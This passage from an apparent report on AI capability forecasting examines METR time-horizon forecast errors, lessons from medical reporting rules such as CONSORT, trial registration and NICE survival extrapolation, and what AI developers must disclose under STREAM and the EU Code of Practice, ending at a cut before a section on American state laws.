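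ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back on a similar expectation. There had been fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August. Progress had sped up, but not by nearly that much. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically.

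Later errors were in the opposite direction. In January 2026, when Opus 4.5 held the record for the longest 50% horizon at about 5 hours, Cotra predicted what the record would be at the end of the year. At the long-run rate of slightly under two doublings a year, it would reach somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra set the median forecast higher, at 24 hours, because the trend might have sped up, and gave a 60% chance that the result would be between about 15 and 40 hours.

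Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of 12 hours in February, so more than half of the doublings predicted for the year had already happened. By March, Cotra thought the January forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

METR's November update found that the best models could finish tasks that take people about a working week. If that corresponds to a 50% horizon of roughly 40 hours, Cotra's January median was 0.7 doublings too low, and the result is at the top of Cotra's range. With less than four weeks left in the year, the March guess looks at least 1.3 doublings too high. Cotra overcorrected after one model's surprising result, which had an error bar of 5 to 66 hours.

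The backtest in the table shows how much of the forecast error came from the choice of trend. It starts with GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025 and projects it 15 months forward at each of ryan_greenblatt's three rates. The last column uses METR's revised estimate for GPT-5, which rose 55% when METR changed its tasks in January 2026.

| Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | Forecast with the revised GPT-5 estimate |
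|---|---|---|
| 210 days (historical) | 10 hours | 16 hours |
| 185 days (2024) | 13 hours | 20 hours |
| 135 days (2025) | 24 hours | 37 hours |

All six forecasts are below 40 hours, but a forecaster who applied the 2025 rate to METR's revised starting point would have come close. The revision affects the forecast almost as much as the difference between the 2024 and 2025 rates. METR replaced much of the test again in November, so the 40-hour figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Anyone who publishes a time horizon forecast should say which version of the test will be used to check it.

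### Extrapolated horizons and real work

A forecast can be right about a benchmark and still wrong about the work the benchmark is supposed to represent. In Naam's November 2026 comparison, extrapolated horizons were 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. For the original AI 2027 scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

A constant ratio would be fairly harmless to a forecaster who knew about it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every 3.6 months, real work would lag the benchmark by about a year and a half. But Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If so, the benchmark trend overstates both the level and the growth rate of the horizon on real work, and the lag will keep getting longer.

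Four months of data from one company is weak evidence for a change in slope. The tasks may also have changed, since employees may give a better model harder work of the same length. The evidence for the gap in level is stronger, and METR had described gaps of this size before. In its January note on the measure's limits, METR reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. METR also estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

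METR also explained that test designers mostly write tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within one or two years. Tasks chosen this way will probably show faster progress than a random sample of work.

Naam also answers the objection that Anthropic may simply be far ahead. A lead can't explain the ratio of 33, because that ratio compares the same models on both sides. It could matter for another of Naam's figures, a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1, which is 133 times the estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google.

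Anthropic could settle the question by publishing internal data like OpenAI's, as Naam urges. Until then, the comparison is a good reason to doubt that a model with a one-week benchmark horizon can do a week of ordinary research work. It is a weaker reason to doubt forecasts of dangerous abilities, because an attacker can choose tasks that suit the model, and a program for breaking into a computer has a clear test of success.

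### Which way the errors have run

Few forecasts of dangerous abilities specify both a level and a date, and very few of those dates have passed. Developers publish their models' scores on hacking tests but seldom publish predictions that anyone could check later. Anthropic's account of its abandoned sixfold buffer suggests that companies may not have good private forecasts either.

In the clearest case from biology, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts around the start of 2025 when an AI would match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected it after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. These majority forecasts were at least five years too late, which is the dangerous direction for a safety forecast to err. The experts relied on judgement rather than a fitted curve, so their error is only weak evidence about extrapolation.

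Loss is the most predictable quantity. With a fixed training recipe and well-chosen data points, forecasters have usually come within about 4%, and sometimes within 1% at more than 100 times the compute used in the fit. Averages over many tasks have been predictable to within several points at ten times the compute, but single tasks have been much less predictable. For time horizons, the dated forecasts covered here missed by 0.7 to 1.8 doublings over up to a year.

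Forecasters who extended the long-run horizon trend predicted too little progress, and those who built in a sharp acceleration predicted too much. The direction of the errors in loss forecasts is mostly unknown, because Choshen and colleagues measured only their size. Forecasts of practical usefulness based on benchmark trends have probably been too high. An error of 1.8 doublings would move the invented company's crossing about ten months earlier or later, to year 4.4 or year 6.1.

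## Reporting rules in medicine and whether they work

The forecasters in the last section had to choose data, curves and starting points, and few committed to those choices publicly in advance. Medical researchers have similar freedom when they analyse a drug trial. Since the 1990s they have written rules to make such choices visible, and other researchers have studied whether the rules change anything.

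### How flexible analysis makes weak results look firm

In 2011 three psychologists, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, showed how quickly ordinary choices by researchers raise the chance of finding an effect that isn't there. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. The psychologists simulated thousands of experiments in which the treatment did nothing, and let an imaginary researcher make some choices after seeing the data.

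| Choice left open | Experiments with a false "significant" result |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add ten people per group after a disappointing result | 7.7% |
| Whether to adjust for sex | 11.7% |
| Whether to leave out one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

A researcher could defend any of these choices and make them without intending to deceive anyone. As a demonstration, Simmons and colleagues ran a real experiment and used the same choices to reach the false conclusion that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students nearly a year and a half younger.

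The best-known version of the problem in drug trials is outcome switching. A heart trial may record deaths, heart attacks, hospital stays and blood pressure, each at several dates. If a useless drug is tested on 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Researchers who present that outcome as the trial's main one have a publishable result, and readers can't see the other 19.

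### What the rules require

The main defence against outcome switching is trial registration. Before a trial starts, researchers enter its main outcome in a public registry, such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov. They can still analyse anything else, but readers can check which outcome they chose before the trial. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 and Marin's forecasts of loss applied the same idea to scaling curves.

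Reporting guidelines cover what researchers publish after a study. The most influential is CONSORT, a checklist for randomised trials that dates from 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items. Several address faults that also occur in scaling curves, as earlier sections showed.

| Item | What a trial report must give | Similar fault in a capability forecast |
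|---|---|---|
| 10 | "any outcomes or analyses that were not prespecified, with reason" | Picking the date of a bend after seeing the data |
| 21c | "How missing data were handled in the analysis" | Silence about models that nobody tested |
| 21d | Any additional analyses, "distinguishing prespecified from post hoc" | Showing one curve after trying several |
| 22b | "losses and exclusions after randomisation, together with reasons" | Leaving out models, tasks or checkpoints |
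| 26 | Each result with "its precision (such as 95% confidence interval)" | Points without error bars |
| 30 | Limitations, including "multiplicity of analyses" | Treating the best of many fits as the only one |

CONSORT also requires a flow diagram that accounts for the people in each group, from random assignment to the final analysis. Suppose 100 patients receive a new drug and 100 receive an old one. Twenty people stop taking the new drug because of side effects, and 48 of the other 80 recover. The report could truthfully give a recovery rate of 60%, against 50% for the old drug. But if none of the 20 recovered, only 48% of everyone assigned to the new drug did. The diagram would show that 20 patients were missing from the analysis, which would prompt readers to ask about them.

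Two other guidelines are closer to forecasting. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, cover models that predict a patient's diagnosis or future health, whether they use regression or machine learning. Researchers must explain how they built the model and handled missing data, and give its performance with confidence intervals. SAMPL, which Lang and Altman published in 2013, covers basic statistics. It asks authors to say how they treated outliers and to check that a straight line suits the data. It also tells them not to extend a regression line, or their interpretation of it, beyond the smallest and largest values in the data. By that rule, no safety forecast in this field would be publishable. (STREAM belongs to the same tradition, as does REFORMS, a checklist for science that uses machine learning.)

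None of these guidelines covers how to run a study. Hopewell and colleagues warn against using CONSORT to grade a trial's quality, because a full and honest report can describe a poor trial.

### Extending survival curves

Some medical decisions require extrapolation, and the people who make them have developed rules for it. NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund, needs to know how much a drug extends patients' lives on average. Most cancer trials end while many patients are still alive, so the drug's maker fits a curve to the share of patients surviving at each date and extends it until everyone has died. The area under that curve is the average survival time.

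Latimer (2011), in *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 14*, reviewed 45 cancer appraisals that NICE had completed by the end of 2009. Of the 32 that extended a fitted curve, 22 gave some reason for choosing that curve, often a very brief one, and none gave a full justification. Latimer recommends the following procedure:

1. Plot how the death rate changes during the trial, to see which types of curve could suit it.
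2. Fit a range of curves. Latimer names six standard ones and suggests more flexible ones if those fail.
3. Compare how well they fit, using scores such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra fitted numbers.
4. Judge whether each curve is believable after the trial ends, using longer studies, disease registries, biology and doctors' opinions.
5. Use the most suitable curve for the main result, and show how the result changes with each of the other plausible ones.

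Latimer gives more weight to the fourth step than to the third when the extrapolation is long, because a good fit describes only the period researchers observed. The document says of omitted data, "Unless a very clear rationale is offered, all data should be included". It singles out the latest points on the curve, which strongly affect the extrapolation, as the newest model does for the invented company.

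A trial of the cancer drug avelumab shows what can happen even when analysts follow this advice. The trial team released results after following every surviving patient for at least 12, 18, 24 and 36 months. In *Evaluation of survival extrapolation in immuno-oncology using multiple pre-planned data cuts*, Bullement, Willis and colleagues (2020) fitted curves to the early results from 88 patients with a rare skin cancer and compared the curves' predictions with what happened.

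| Curve | AIC, 12-month data (lower is better) | Predicted 3-year survival, 12-month data | Predicted 3-year survival, 24-month data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 377.7 | 21.9% | 26.1% |
| Log-logistic | 379.3 | 20.6% | 24.7% |
| Spline with one knot | 379.3 | 25.5% | 30.1% |
| Actual result | | 32.1% | 32.1% |

By a common rule of thumb, AIC scores within two points of each other give little reason to prefer one curve over another. All three curves also matched survival at 12 months to within one percentage point. An analyst who chose the curve with the lowest score would have picked the log-normal and missed the three-year result by 10 percentage points. The spline did better because it could level off. Doctors expected this, since some patients on this type of drug survive for years.

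Several of Bullement's co-authors worked for avelumab's maker, which gains from a higher survival estimate, and the team judged the curves after the outcome was known. Still, the higher estimate was closer to the actual survival rate. More worryingly, the actual rate fell outside the range of the three curves' estimates, 20.6% to 25.5%. Publishing several curves shows that the choice of curve affects the estimate, but all of them can be wrong in the same direction.

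The choice of how to extend survival curves beyond the end of a trial can decide whether patients get a drug. *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival* (Latimer and Adler, 2022) describes NICE's appraisal of pembrolizumab for cancer of the oesophagus. The committee found four ways of extending the curves credible, with average gains of between 0.50 and 1.07 quality-adjusted life-years (each equal to a year in full health). If the drug added £30,000 to the cost of treating each patient, the cost per quality-adjusted life-year would be £60,000 with the smallest gain and £28,000 with the largest. NICE's usual limit at the time was between £20,000 and £30,000. *Application of dynamic modeling for survival estimation in advanced renal cell carcinoma* reports that two approaches estimated average survival on another drug, nivolumab, at 51.5 and 30.8 months. Their estimates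 for the older drug in the same trial differed by less than three months.

The choice of curve also affects the error bars. Kearns, Stevens and colleagues (2019), in *How Uncertain is the Survival Extrapolation?*, fitted seven curves to invented data on 400 patients followed for up to a year. In one data set, the simplest curve assumed a constant death rate, estimated at 1.16 a year with a standard error of 0.14. Because that rate is the curve's only parameter, the standard error was still 0.14 at four years, long after the data ended. With a slightly more flexible curve, the standard error grew from 0.16 at six months to 0.31 at three and a half years. Across the plausible curves, the stated uncertainty in average survival differed by up to a factor of seven, sometimes when the central estimates were nearly the same. An extrapolated curve may therefore have narrow error bars only because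 the analyst chose a rigid equation.

Judging which curves are believable also leaves room for bias. Rutherford, Lambert and colleagues (2020), in *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 21*, call it "inherently subjective" to assess an extrapolation after seeing it. One remedy they mention is to ask experts what long-term survival they expect before they see the curves, although few appraisals had tried this. NICE can also fund a drug temporarily while its trial continues. It did so for tisagenlecleucel, a leukaemia treatment for which the estimated share of cured patients varied by 35 percentage points between models. But Latimer and Adler report that, apart from drugs funded this way, NICE rarely later checks an extrapolation thoroughly.

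### Averaging curves and using the cautious end

Toxicologists need to find a dose of a chemical below which harm is unlikely, and for decades they used the highest dose at which an experiment had shown no statistically significant harm. This rewarded experiments too small to detect harm. If three of ten animals on a dose develop tumours and none of ten untreated animals do, a standard one-sided test gives p = 0.11, so the dose counts as having no observed effect. With 15 of 50 animals against none of 50, the proportions are the same but the p-value is below 0.0001.

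More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, set out the European Food Safety Authority's preferred replacement. The assessor first chooses a small but meaningful amount of harm, often a 10% extra risk:

extra risk = (risk at the dose − background risk) / (1 − background risk)

If 5% of untreated animals develop tumours, a 10% extra risk means that 14.5% develop them at a given dose. The assessor then fits a standard set of curves to the data from all the doses. For measurements such as organ weight there are 16 candidates, because each of eight equations is fitted under two assumptions about scatter. Software averages the results, giving more weight to curves that fit better, and produces a range for the dose that would cause the chosen level of harm. Regulators normally take the lower end of the range, which has a 95%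 chance of being below the true dose, and divide it by further safety factors.

This gives companies a reason to run better experiments, because a poor experiment produces a wide range, and the low bottom end of that range leads to a stricter limit. Capability forecasts could work the same way if developers planned around the early end of the range of crossing dates. A company with a small or outdated test would then have to prepare sooner, and better measurement would give it more time.

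The averaging itself transfers less well, as the invented company's five curves show. Analysts often set the weights from AIC, which for a least-squares fit is n·ln(S/n) + 2k. The symbols mean the same as in the BIC formula, except that k also counts the scatter as a parameter. Each curve's weight is proportional to e^(−AIC/2). For small samples, statisticians recommend AICc, a corrected version that adds (2k² + 2k)/(n − k − 1). Bullement and colleagues calculated AICc even though they had 88 patients.

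| Curve | Crossing date | Weight from AIC | Weight from AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking doubling times | 4.35 | 31% | 2% |
| Quadratic | 4.57 | 22% | 1% |
| Straight line | 5.24 | 9% | 19% |
| S-curve, ceiling at 13 | 5.80 | 25% | 51% |
| S-curve, ceiling at 11 | Never | 13% | 26% |

AIC gives 53% of the weight to curves that cross before year 5.0, when the safeguards will be ready, while AICc gives them only 3%. AICc's correction adds 6 points for a curve with two adjustable numbers and 13.3 for one with three, which outweighs any difference in fit. The cautious end of the range also moves. If we ignore the uncertainty within each curve, the earliest date with at least 5% of the weight at or before it is 4.35 with AIC and 5.24 with AICc. A company that published only the averaged date would hide from readers that its choice of formula had in effect decided which curve to use.

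More and colleagues also try to avoid extrapolating. They recommend choosing an amount of harm within the range the experiment observed, and questioning whether the study is suitable if the amount lies outside that range. The weights reflect how well each curve fits the data, so they are a reasonable guide to which curve to trust within that range. The avelumab trial showed that they can be a poor guide to what happens after the data end.

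### Whether registration and checklists changed anything

The largest body of evidence on CONSORT compares journals that endorse it with journals that don't. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarised a Cochrane review (a systematic review done to an established medical standard) of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reports in endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of those differences were statistically significant at the reviewers' strict 1% level.

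Journals that endorse a checklist may also have better editors, stricter reviewers and more experienced authors, so the comparison can't show that CONSORT caused the improvement. Before-and-after studies have a similar weakness, because reporting may have been improving anyway. *Assessment of reporting quality of randomized controlled trials* examined trials of one type of dietary fibre and found that reporting improved significantly on 15 of 36 items after the 2010 version of CONSORT, including flow diagrams, descriptions of additional analyses and registration. The other 21 items did not change significantly.

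A randomised experiment avoids these problems. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* describes one in journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require authors to submit a completed checklist. When authors revised their papers, half got a tool that produced a checklist tailored to their trial, and the others got only a tool for drawing the flow diagram. The finished papers reported 51% of the relevant items with the checklist tool and 47% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Even the checklist group's papers left out about half of the items. This is evidence against one tool, which authors used late in the process, and does not show that checklists in general are useless.

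Compliance is poor in leading journals too. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial published in five leading medical journals over several weeks against its registry entry or protocol. All five journals endorsed CONSORT. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to send the journal a correction letter. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that the trials left out 354 prespecified outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so, an average of more than five of each per trial. These counts include minor outcomes, so they overstate how often a trial's main finding changed.

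The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters. In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues analysed the researchers' replies and found that many misunderstood the rules, for example by arguing that they could specify outcomes after a trial had begun. Registration still helped, because Goldacre's team could not have found the discrepancies without the registry entries. But someone had to check the published trials against those entries, and the journals that had promised to enforce the rules mostly had not done so.

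Heart research has produced striking figures on registration. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) reviewed 55 large drug and supplement trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. (This Kaplan is a health researcher, not Anthropic's chief science officer.) Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards.

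None of the earlier trials had registered before publication, and all of the later ones had. Registration is therefore a plausible explanation for the change in results, but anything else that changed around 2000 could also be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin checked several alternatives. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Nearly all the later trials had industry support, which would be expected to push results towards benefit. A shortage of promising new heart drugs is harder to rule out, because approvals had been falling since about 1998.

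The best evidence for registration comes from the later trials. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, roughly half of these trials could have reported success, close to the earlier rate of 57%. Switching outcomes would therefore be enough to produce the gap, though this doesn't prove that the earlier researchers did so.

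Psychologists have tried a stronger form of registration called the registered report, in which a journal reviews the question and method and agrees to publish before the researchers collect data. Neither the researchers nor the journal then gains from a positive result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for the first hypothesis they tested, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

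The two groups also differed in what they tested. Many registered reports repeated earlier experiments, sometimes because someone doubted the original results, and researchers may choose the format for riskier ideas. The repeated experiments explain little of the gap, since only half of the 30 registered reports that tested new ideas found support for them. Riskier ideas alone can't explain the rest, because a 96% success rate would require psychologists to be almost always right and to run experiments large enough to detect nearly every real effect.

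### Many analysts and many analyses

Registration fixes one analysis in advance, but a different team might have registered a different one. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters by giving 29 teams the same data and asking them whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. The teams chose different statistical models and adjusted for different things, such as a player's position or league. Their estimates of the odds of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for light-skinned players, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

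The teams had no incentive to reach a particular answer, and neither their expertise nor the quality ratings that other teams gave their methods explained much of the spread. The confidence interval in any one of the 29 analyses left out most of this disagreement. The study covers only one vaguely worded question, so the spread may be smaller where researchers agree on what they are measuring.

Recruiting 29 teams takes a lot of work. In 2016 Steegen and colleagues proposed an easier alternative, multiverse analysis, in which one team lists the reasonable options at each step, runs every combination and publishes all the results. The invented company could do this with the four sets of models from the table of exclusions and two of its curves.

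| Models left out | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.24 | 4.57 |
| Years 0 and 0.5 | 4.96 | 4.52 |
| Year 3.5 | 5.60 | 5.08 |
| All three | 5.30 | 6.21 |

The eight crossing dates range over 20 months, and three of them come before the safeguards are ready. Exclusions move the date by up to eight months with the straight line and by 20 months with the quadratic, mainly because the last fit in the table estimates three numbers from five points and shows progress slowing slightly. Many analysts would refuse to run that fit, and without it the latest date is 5.60.

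So a multiverse still depends on someone's view of what is reasonable, and a company could make an alarming date look like an outlier by adding dozens of poor analyses that give later dates. Three early crossings in eight fits also do not mean a 38% chance of an early crossing, because the fits share most of their data and are not a random sample of all possible fits. The table shows whether a conclusion survives other people's analysis choices, and the conclusion that the safeguards will be ready in time does not hold across all eight fits.

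### How far the comparison with AI goes

The lessons from medicine that apply best to AI forecasting concern the choices analysts make after seeing the data. Leaving out a model because its result is inconvenient biases a forecast, just as leaving out a patient for that reason biases a trial. Recording the curve and threshold in advance would let readers detect a later change to either, as a trial registry does for changes to a trial's plan. NICE's procedure for survival curves is an even closer match, because its analysts also extrapolate from short-term data to make a decision that can't wait, and the company that benefits from the answer usually fits the curve.

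The statistics used in medical trials apply less well to AI forecasts. Bullement and colleagues treated 88 patients as a small sample, while a forecaster may have only eight models. A trial assigns patients to treatments at random, so its confidence interval shows how much the result would vary if chance had divided the patients differently. No one draws AI models at random from a population, and a company's successive models share code, data and staff, so eight of them may contain less information than eight independent observations. A forecaster can therefore follow the format of a trial report, including its confidence intervals, without gaining the same assurance.

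Medical analysts can also check an extrapolation against outside facts. Survival can't fall below zero, registries record how long earlier patients with the disease lived, and death rates in the general population give a lower limit on patients' death rates in later years. A forecaster extrapolating AI capability beyond month-long tasks has no registry of earlier AI systems that went through that range.

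AI capability tests also change over time. The avelumab trial allowed a clean test of its early forecasts because the drug stayed the same and every data release counted deaths the same way. METR, by contrast, changed its tasks twice in 2026. A plan registered a year earlier might specify a test that has since become too easy for the best models. This is a reason to record changes to the plan, as CONSORT's item 10 requires, but only a weak reason not to register one.

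Commercial secrecy is a problem in both fields. Latimer notes that NICE's independent assessors often can't see data on individual patients, which the drug's maker holds, and concludes that the maker must present enough analysis to convince them. AI developers can also argue, as Anthropic did to justify redacting METR's assessment, that the details could help competitors. A table of survival times would help a rival drug company much less. But that argument doesn't justify withholding the number of models left out of a fit or the dates that other curves gave, which reveal little about how to train a model.

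The larger difference is that an AI developer can post a scaling curve on its own website without anyone's approval. In medicine, NICE can decline to recommend a drug if it doubts the extrapolation, and a journal can reject an unregistered trial. Even so, the journals in Goldacre's study let most discrepancies through. A checklist for scaling curves would therefore start with less enforcement than the medical one, which researchers already follow only in part.

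## What AI developers must or are asked to disclose now

AI developers have no equivalent of CONSORT or TRIPOD+AI for reporting capability forecasts. But researchers have written checklists that cover part of what such a guideline would, and governments have begun to demand safety documents from the largest developers.

Suppose the invented company publishes only one sentence, saying its models will reach the capability threshold in about two years, at year 5.60. The date comes from a straight line fitted without the company's newest model. Including that model moves the line's date to year 5.24, and a quadratic fitted to all eight points gives year 4.57. The safeguards will be ready at year 5.0. A good disclosure rule would require the company to report the omitted model and the two earlier dates.

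### Checklists written by researchers

The checklist closest to this task is the one Li and colleagues wrote after surveying 51 papers on scaling. Its questions cover four stages of a study:

- **Equation:** its form, its variables, and the principles behind it.
- **Training:** how many models the researchers trained, at what sizes and on what data, and how they counted parameters and compute.
- **Data collection:** which checkpoints they tested, and whether they changed the raw results, for example by interpolating.
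- **Fitting:** the loss function, algorithm and starting values, whether they dropped any points, and how they checked the result.

The answers to some of these questions can change a forecast, even though the questions seem minor. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and researchers disagree about whether to count these "embedding" parameters as part of the model's size. When Li and colleagues left them out of the parameter counts in one data set, the fitted scaling laws changed substantially, and the difference grew at larger scales. The results also varied dramatically when they trained every model at one fixed learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) instead of finding the best rate for each.

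Their survey found that papers were better at describing the training than at giving readers the means to redo the analysis.

| What the paper provided | Papers, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the equation's variables | 36 |
| Description of the evaluation | 29 |
| Description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or model checkpoints | 17 |

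Some of the best-known company papers were among the least open. OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper and Meta's Llama 3 paper were all released without analysis code, checkpoints or scores, and only the Chinchilla paper specified its fitting method. Most of the 51 papers reported no meaningful check of whether their scaling law was right.

If the invented company answered the checklist honestly, readers would learn that it had dropped its newest model but not about the quadratic, because the checklist covers the equation the researchers used and not the ones they tried and rejected. The company could also easily satisfy the question about checking the result, which gives extrapolation, confidence intervals and goodness of fit as examples, by reporting that its seven-model line has an R-squared of 0.976. The line through all eight models has a slightly lower R-squared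 of 0.974.

A more general checklist would reveal the quadratic too. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, set out 32 items for scientists who use machine learning as evidence for a scientific claim, such as how well anyone can predict children's life outcomes. A team of 19 researchers from several fields agreed on the list. If we treat a forecaster's fitted curve as the "model" in these items, several of them apply directly:

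| Item | What researchers must report |
|---|---|
| 4a | Whether they excluded any samples, and why |
| 4c | Every transformation of the raw data |
| 5a | "Detailed descriptions of all models trained" |
| 5d | How they selected the models they report |
| 7b | Uncertainty estimates, and how they calculated them |

Item 4a would cover the missing model, 4c any smoothing, and 5a the quadratic, but scaling forecasts mostly fall outside the checklist's scope. Kapoor and colleagues exclude research on machine-learning methods, where a model's performance is often itself the claim. They also exclude quantitative work that uses no machine learning, which would include a straight line fitted with a calculator. They say parts of the checklist could still be useful for methods research. A developer could adopt it voluntarily but would not be breaking it by leaving these details out.

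Kapoor and colleagues also review evidence on whether outsiders can get the data behind a result. In 2019, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a checklist that recommended sharing code and data but did not require it. The share of papers that included them rose from about half to over 75%, although some of that rise might have happened without the checklist. In biomedicine, authors who had promised to provide data on request failed to do so for 1,669 of 1,792 papers. Even full access doesn't guarantee that a result can be reproduced. Two editors of a journal issue on predicting life outcomes spent 13 months trying to rerun the code for 12 papers and succeeded with 7.

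STREAM is narrower than either list but much more relevant to safety decisions. McCaslin and colleagues designed its 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report can earn no, half or full credit for each criterion. One criterion requires a confidence interval or similar measure for each test result, and full credit also requires the number of runs. Reports that met this criterion would provide error bars for the newest point on a scaling curve.

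Another criterion covers forecasts. For half credit, a developer must say how better prompting and tools might improve the model over the next three to six months. If it will release the model openly, it must also cover the next 12 to 24 months. For full credit, it must also briefly explain this forecast and tentatively predict when a model in the same family might reach a capability or risk threshold. The threshold prediction need not include a number, and the developer can simply say whether the next release might be close to a threshold.

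McCaslin and colleagues give an example of good practice in which an imaginary company expects a 1.3-fold improvement in its current model within three to four months and a 1.5-fold improvement from its next one. The company bases the first figure on "analysis of historical performance trends and preliminary testing", but gives no data, equation or range for either figure. By this standard, the company could get full credit for year 5.60 by adding a few words about better tools and a short explanation, such as that recent progress should continue.

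A report could fully meet every STREAM criterion and still give readers no way to check its predicted date. STREAM's light treatment of forecasts is understandable, since McCaslin and colleagues wanted a standard that safety teams could meet without much extra work.

### How published model reports measured up

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. For most tests, two of them scored the report independently, and then all three settled any disagreements. They sent their findings to the companies for comment.

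| Model report | Criteria at least partly met | Labelled intervals on the virology test | Human scores on the virology test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | No | Yes |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Yes | No |

The three companies left out different things, so a report combining their best practices could have met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and stating which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

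Missing confidence intervals matter most for small tests. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. A score near 50% on that set has a 95% confidence interval of about 17 percentage points either way, by the formula for a single test score. A forecaster who plotted such scores without error bars could easily mistake noise for a trend.

The o3 report shows how a missing detail can hide a trend. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a virology test in which each question had one correct choice, and both scored 59%. The test's designers, SecureBio, later recommended a harder version in which a model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. A forecaster who used only OpenAI's figures would have seen no improvement from o1 to o3.

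Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The original chart showed that Gemini was improving, but not that it had already reached expert level.

Some reports did include forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues credit OpenAI and Anthropic with stating, in their o3 and Claude 4 reports, how long they expected their models to stay below the next capability threshold. Such statements are useful because outsiders can later compare them with what happened.

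Reed and colleagues chose companies that already disclosed more than most, so their results probably make the industry of 2025 look more open than it was. But they had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, and companies have since replaced the models covered in those reports several times. Their findings are therefore better evidence of which details companies tend to omit than of how any company reports now.

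### The European code

The most direct official rule on forecasts is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign it must write a safety framework that sorts each major risk into tiers. For each risk, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached. The estimates may be "time ranges or probability distributions", and companies must support them with "justifications, including underlying assumptions and uncertainties".

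This provision goes further than STREAM because it requires a company that gives a date to discuss how uncertain that date is. But the invented company could still comply without mentioning either of its other dates. It could write that it expects to cross the threshold at about year 5.60, assuming steady growth, and that the date is uncertain because it has tested only a few models. The provision doesn't require the company to disclose the data, the equation, the number of models left out or the results of other fits.

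Signatories also agree to consider extrapolations of research trends when they identify risks, and the code lists forecasts of computing use and algorithmic efficiency among the information they may gather. But it does not say how companies should extrapolate or what they should show. Its requirements for testing are stricter. Full evaluations must meet standards of scientific rigour in an appendix, although the lighter tests that companies run between full assessments need not.

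Companies must give the European AI Office, which oversees the code, their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office could therefore ask the invented company for its data. The public sees much less, because companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a major risk.

Companies must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months and explain any changes in a log with dates and version numbers. After a few years, these records may allow the AI Office to compare old estimates with the dates on which models reached each tier. The code does not require companies to make that comparison.

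The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice describe it on artificialintelligenceact.eu as a voluntary way to meet the legal duties in the EU's AI Act. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) listed 29 signatories in February 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and gave August 2, 2026 as the start of full enforcement. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

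### American state laws

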